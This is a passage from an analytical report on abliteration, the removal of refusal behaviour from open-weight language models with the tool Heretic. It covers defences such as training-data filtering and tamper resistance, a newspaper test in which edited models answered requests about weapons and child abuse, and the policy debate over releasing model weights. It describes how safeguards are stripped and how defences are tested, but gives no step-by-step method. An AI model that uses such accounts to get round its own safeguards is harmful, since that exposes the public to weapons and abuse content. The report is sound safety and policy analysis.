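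The Heretic result is the most relevant of these, but it may not last. By late 2026 Heretic's default method no longer looked for a refusal direction, and Young points out that defences that disguise the direction may lose their value against such methods. The percentages above are also hard to compare. *INSEP* (2026), which presents another defence against abliteration, lists how earlier defences were originally tested, and some used their own measures. There is also little sign that this protection carries over to fine-tuning. One defended model in *TamperBench* had been trained against simulated removal of the refusal direction, but it showed no clear advantage after Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned it.

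### Leaving the knowledge out

Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on the same amount of text. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

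The filter first checked text for keywords that a language model had drawn from about 24,000 specialist documents. More than 90% of the text contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. The stricter version discarded everything else. In a looser version, a second program read the suspect documents in the final stage of training and let the harmless ones back in. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

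The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On a version of the WMDP biology questions that didn't let the models compare the possible answers, they scored no better than chance. They also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on some 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. A rival defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful material, quickly failed after training on harmless encyclopedia articles. The same training had no effect on the filtered models.

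This is expected if filtered models lack the knowledge, since fine-tuning then has to teach them the subject. Fine-tuning a TAR model recovers knowledge already in its weights. Heretic could remove a filtered model's refusals, but it couldn't add the missing knowledge of biology.

O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about how far this result extends. Ten thousand steps is not much training, and an Effective Altruism Forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that it probably cost about $200. The researchers think good data may be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to assemble. They did not test how much of that material an attacker would need. If one person compiled and shared it, others would not have to pay for it again.

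The models were also small and well behind the best of their size, and the researchers never trained them to follow instructions. Multiple-choice tests are a crude measure of dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original WMDP biology questions, so they removed the questions that other models could guess without reading them. TAR's scores came from the original set, which is a reason for caution about them. Nobody has established how the protection changes with model size.

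Filtering offers little protection when the user supplies the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with the help of a language model and gave the filtered models a passage containing each answer. With the passages, these models did well, much like the unfiltered model. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the passages, but no combination of defences survived both fine-tuning and a supplied passage. The researchers note that someone who can find the right passage could read it without a model, so the model may add little. This argument is reasonable for a simple fact but less convincing for a long technical document that a beginner would need help to understand and apply.

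### Whether a filtered model can recognise malicious use

Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago's business school, raised a different objection. He told the Financial Times that models trained without dangerous material could be "naive" and fail to notice when someone was using them maliciously. He said it was "not clear at all" that leaving out harmful data would produce a "goody two-shoes". This matters in practice because OpenAI trained its open-weight GPT-OSS models on filtered data.

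Some evidence supports him. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models were trained on data with toxic and otherwise harmful text filtered out, then given safety training. These models were sometimes easier to trick with adversarial prompts than models that had seen the harmful text. In O'Brien and colleagues' own tests of models from one of the studies, filtering did not consistently improve resistance to fine-tuning either.

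Their explanation is that knowledge differs from a tendency to behave in a certain way. A model can be abusive, or try to comply with a harmful request, without knowing any rare facts, and it may need examples of such behaviour to learn to avoid it. Detailed technical knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so removing them from the training data can leave a gap in what the model knows. This explanation fits the results so far, but it is a hypothesis. It also gives less reason to expect that removing documents would prevent help with computer attacks, which draw heavily on ordinary programming.

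*Deep Ignorance* doesn't directly address Ethayarajh's objection, because its models had no refusal training and its tests measured their knowledge rather than their ability to detect malicious users. His objection matters most for a model that still has its safeguards, particularly if a user pastes in the missing information and the model fails to detect the danger. It matters less after abliteration. Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggested that a model can still detect that a request is harmful after it has stopped refusing, so detection no longer prevents misuse at that point, although a gap in the model's knowledge still might.

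## What has been observed since release, and the arguments over open weights

Since Heretic's release, some evidence has emerged of how people use it outside research papers, mostly from journalists, security companies and Weidmann himself. The evidence is fairly good on how easily people can make edited models and how many exist, but poor on how much harm these models have caused.

### The Financial Times test

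In May 2026 the Financial Times published tests it had run with Alice, Noam Schwartz's AI security company. Reporters edited Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times. The edited model then responded on topics that the original had refused to discuss. The tests also covered a version of Google's Gemma 3. Edited models answered requests about biological and chemical weapons, malware, the theft of card details, and the sexual abuse of children.

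The test confirms that a non-specialist can do what the laboratory studies described. It is weaker evidence of danger, since the newspaper gave no refusal rates and did not report that experts had checked the answers or compared them with what a search engine finds. One question was about how poisonous a substance is, which a toxicology reference would also list. That objection doesn't apply to the stories about child abuse, because the text itself is harmful regardless of its accuracy.

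Google replied that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it rigorously evaluates its models before launch. GitHub said it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows source code that someone could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and benefits security researchers on balance. Meta declined to comment. A person close to the company said it assesses what its models can do before releasing them, and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can sufficiently reduce that risk.

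None of those who replied disputes that the refusals can be removed. It is unclear from the account of Meta's policy what counts as a mitigation. If trained refusals count, the policy relies on a safeguard that a reporter removed in ten minutes.

### What the counts can show

Weidmann's count of more than 3,500 edited models and 13 million downloads covers only models made with Heretic. According to Michigan Public, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models in spring 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 there in July, but that figure also includes models tagged "uncensored" or "heretic", so the difference between the two counts doesn't measure growth over those months.

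Download counts don't measure how many people use a model. One person may download a dozen models and never open most of them, while a company may download one and serve it to thousands of customers. The counts also miss copies that people share privately. The number of models is imprecise too, because uploaders choose their own tags and often post the same model in several sizes or formats. Neither figure measures harm, since people can use a model without causing harm, and private use goes unseen.

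The counts show that the supply of models with their safeguards removed has grown about tenfold in two years. They also fit Weidmann's statement that he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. A developer who publishes a model can't expect much delay before someone releases a version that no longer refuses requests.

### Reports of misuse

The known cases are anecdotes. Michigan Public found several accounts on X whose owners said they had used abliterated models to make pornography. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, a person in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted AI help with scam calls was advised to try Heretic. That last case comes from Alice, which sells safety testing and so has some interest in drawing attention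 to the problem.

These reports show that people with bad intentions know about such models, but not that a model gave any of them useful help or that an attack followed. Nobody can tell how representative the reports are, since a careful criminal would not discuss these models on a forum that researchers read.

In September 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had yet appeared. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which handles serious computer attacks, had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using software, originally written for authorised security testing, that lets AI agents carry out much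 of an intrusion. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to this software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

The resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models. The NCSC did not say how many attackers used open-weight models instead, or whether anyone had removed the refusals from the open-weight models. Its finding therefore supports the claim that open-weight models help attackers, but it is not evidence about abliteration in particular.

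The agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. They involved no novel weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Organisations with poor security are still at greater risk than before, because attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

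### The case against release

The argument against publishing the weights of highly capable models has four premises: anyone can remove the safeguards, nobody can reverse the release, nobody can monitor the use, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. If all four hold, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model today will be available in an open-weight model within about a year, and no company will be able to refuse, monitor or cut off the people who use it.

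Tampering experiments support the claim that open-weight safeguards are fragile well, with a partial exception for knowledge that a developer has filtered out of the training data. Defenders of release answer that closed models fail too. Michigan Public notes that people have used popular chatbots with their guardrails in place to plan mass violence, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* refers to the disclosure in September 2026 that someone had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. These cases are good evidence against the view that closed models are safe, but open and closed models still differ because the company behind a hosted model can respond to misuse.

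It is hard to deny that a release is permanent. One reply is that old models matter less over time. This argument is reasonably strong for computer attacks, because a model that can exploit last year's flaws becomes less useful as people install the fixes, but it is weak for chemistry and biology, where there is often nothing to patch. Permanence also has a benefit, since a hospital or laboratory that builds its work on a downloaded model can keep using it even if the supplier later decides to withdraw it.

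Even if developers cannot monitor private use, others may notice when a criminal acts, for example by entering a network or buying materials. The NCSC says current AI-driven attacks are easy to detect, though it warns that future tools may be harder to spot. Waiting until a criminal acts means detection comes late, and it could come too late in the case of a weapon. An AI company can count suspicious requests to its hosted model, but no one has an equivalent record for edited models, so the absence of documented harm is weak evidence that they are safe.

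Most estimates put open-weight models six months to a year behind the strongest closed models. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November 2026 that open-weight models were "getting almost as good as frontier models". The usual reply is that even a short lag gives companies time to find and fix their own flaws with the strongest closed models before attackers have anything comparable. But Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as a result.

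Another reply is that attackers lose very little if one American company keeps its weights private while others go on publishing comparable models. CBS News reports that China has embraced open-weight models and that researchers think this is narrowing its gap with the United States. The argument is strong against restraint by a single company in the middle of the field, but much weaker for a developer about to publish the most capable open-weight model so far, because there is no substitute for that model yet.

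### The case for release

Research is the benefit of open weights with the clearest record. Andy Arditi and colleagues needed access to weights to find a refusal direction, and others needed it to test defences against its removal. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about the result. Developers could instead give vetted researchers private access, but the developers would then choose who examined their products. Researchers could also study only small, older models, but their findings might not apply to larger, newer ones.

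Privacy is a plainer benefit of open weights, since a doctor, lawyer or journalist can run a model on confidential papers without sending them to another company. Running models this way also makes monitoring impossible, so no technical improvement will give society both full privacy and full monitoring.

The argument from defence is that people who protect systems need to see what an attacker's tools can do. A model that refuses to write attack code is of limited use to someone paid to test a bank's network. heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) describes a start-up that earns money from models with the refusals removed. According to the article, this helps security teams but creates new risks of misuse. Fight for the Future (2026), an American digital-rights group, argues more broadly that people need to be able to study AI systems, both to counter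 attacks on voting and benefits systems and to recognise when a system is manipulating or profiling them.

Chismon's warning counts against part of this argument. If attackers can use new tools sooner than defenders, giving both the same model may help attackers more, at least for a while. Defenders could also get unrestricted models through a vetting scheme, although small organisations and researchers in poorer countries would probably find it hardest to qualify.

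Of the reasons for open weights, competition and the spread of power are the closest to Weidmann's own. Open weights let a small firm build a product without asking a rival's permission, and they let users decide what a model should discuss. Yet openness doesn't necessarily disperse power. Fight for the Future, responding to a manifesto by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that if everyone who uses AI runs a system designed by Meta, "then we will have lost", even if the system is fully open source. The group suspected Meta of copying Google's approach to the Android phone system, which was to give software away to win the market and add company control later. Distribution is also concentrated, because most edited models are hosted on Hugging Face, which the chipmaker Nvidia has moved to buy.

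### Marginal risk in 2024 and in 2026

Both sides can list real effects, so the useful question is how much a release adds. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for answering it:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
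3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk that remains.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied these steps to earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found that most had skipped some of the steps. They concluded that the existing research was not enough to measure the marginal risk of open models. They also worked through two cases. They judged the added risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, since attackers had other tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, since open image generators had made such pictures much easier to produce and defences were weak.

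The conclusion about images still seems to hold. Transformer, the publication Stokel-Walker writes for, reported in June 2026 that Hugging Face was hosting tools for making fake nude images of senior American politicians. However, those tools are image models, not language models.

The conclusion about software flaws needs revising. Stokel-Walker cites a September 2026 study in which Anthropic found that a recent open-weight model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. With its safeguards removed, the same model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. A 12% success rate is significant when attempts cost little and a computer can check the result. Together with the NCSC's report, these findings make it hard to keep calling the added risk low in every area.

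It is unclear how high the added risk now is. The flaws in Anthropic's test were already known, so an up-to-date browser should be protected against many such attacks. The NCSC also said that the AI agents' tools "provide no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get. The added risk therefore seems to lie mostly in the number, speed and cost of attacks. Kapoor and colleagues' framework can cover this, but only if the person applying it counts more attacks of an existing kind as added risk.

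There is still little evidence on the fourth step for biological and chemical weapons. The Financial Times showed that edited models answer questions about them. A proper test would measure whether people using an edited model get further with a realistic task than similar people using only a search engine and a library.

The framework also has a weakness when developers apply it to successive releases. A company that compares its new model only with the best open-weight model already available will usually find a small difference, and so will the next company. After ten releases, the total difference could be large even though each release appeared to add little. Developers would avoid this by keeping a fixed baseline, such as what an attacker could do with no open-weight model at all.

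### Between full release and none

Because refusals are so easy to remove, a developer learns little about the risk of releasing a model by testing it as it ships. OpenAI tested GPT-OSS more realistically before releasing it in 2025. Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at the company trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in computer attacks, then measured what those versions could do, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The altered models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. GPT-OSS added at most a little biological capability beyond that of other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

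This is the right kind of test, because it examines the model an attacker would have after some effort. But it depends on OpenAI having tried at least as hard as future attackers will, and their methods will keep improving after the weights are released. OpenAI also ran the test, set the threshold and had a commercial interest in the result. The comparison with other open-weight models is also subject to the moving baseline problem.

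Hosting platforms can remove models after release. Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 it removed one edited model whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that other models by the same uploader, and models from other people marketed for similar purposes, were still available, and the company did not explain the difference. A rule about what a model is designed for is hard to apply to abliteration, because abliteration is not specific to any one use, and the rule may mostly encourage uploaders to choose blander names.

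Taking down models whose safeguards have been stripped could still do some good. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can strip the safeguards themselves, but sees a gap between that and distributing ready-made models on a mass scale. Heretic has narrowed that gap for small models, but it probably remains wider for the largest ones, which need expensive hardware to edit.

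The program itself is harder to suppress than the models edited with it. The Heretic Project has put its official releases on IPFS, a network that lets many computers store and share a file without a central host, and each release is only 200 to 300 kilobytes. The edited models are many gigabytes each. When Weidmann reviewed the situation, a few people had copied some to the Chinese site ModelScope, but almost all of them were on Hugging Face.

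In May 2026 a firm representing Meta sent the Heretic Project a legal notice, and the project removed every model derived from Llama from the repositories it controlled. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* summarises the project's statement, in which Weidmann signs himself "Chief Heretic" and uses the language of the Inquisition, "recanting" the models. He closes by wishing that AI remain "controlled by those who have always known what is best for humanity", which the summary treats as sincere but which reads as sarcasm. Meta's exact claims are not public, but *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* suggests that they probably concern the Llama licence, which restricts some uses.

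The notice worked against a known person who ran an official project, but it would do less against an anonymous uploader. It also did not remove Heretic, which can still edit any copy of Llama that a user has. Not every developer could send such a notice, since the licences for Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS allow anyone to modify and redistribute the models. The Free Software Foundation also objected to the Llama 3.1 licence on principle in January 2025. Slashdot's *FSF* quotes it as saying that such terms claim powers that belong to "lawmaking by democratically-elected governments".

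Governments have so far mostly not restricted open weights. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting them for the time being and recommended that the government collect evidence of risk. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged their release. Some members of Congress have since become worried. In April 2026 NCITE, the counterterrorism research consortium, demonstrated abliterated models to House members. Afterward Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, called it "frightening" how easy the material was to get.

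The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes above a certain amount of training computation. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must test them adversarially and reduce serious risks, whether or not they publish the weights. Under guidance that the European Commission issued in 2025, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Abliteration uses a tiny fraction of that, so these duties would rarely apply to a person who runs Heretic.
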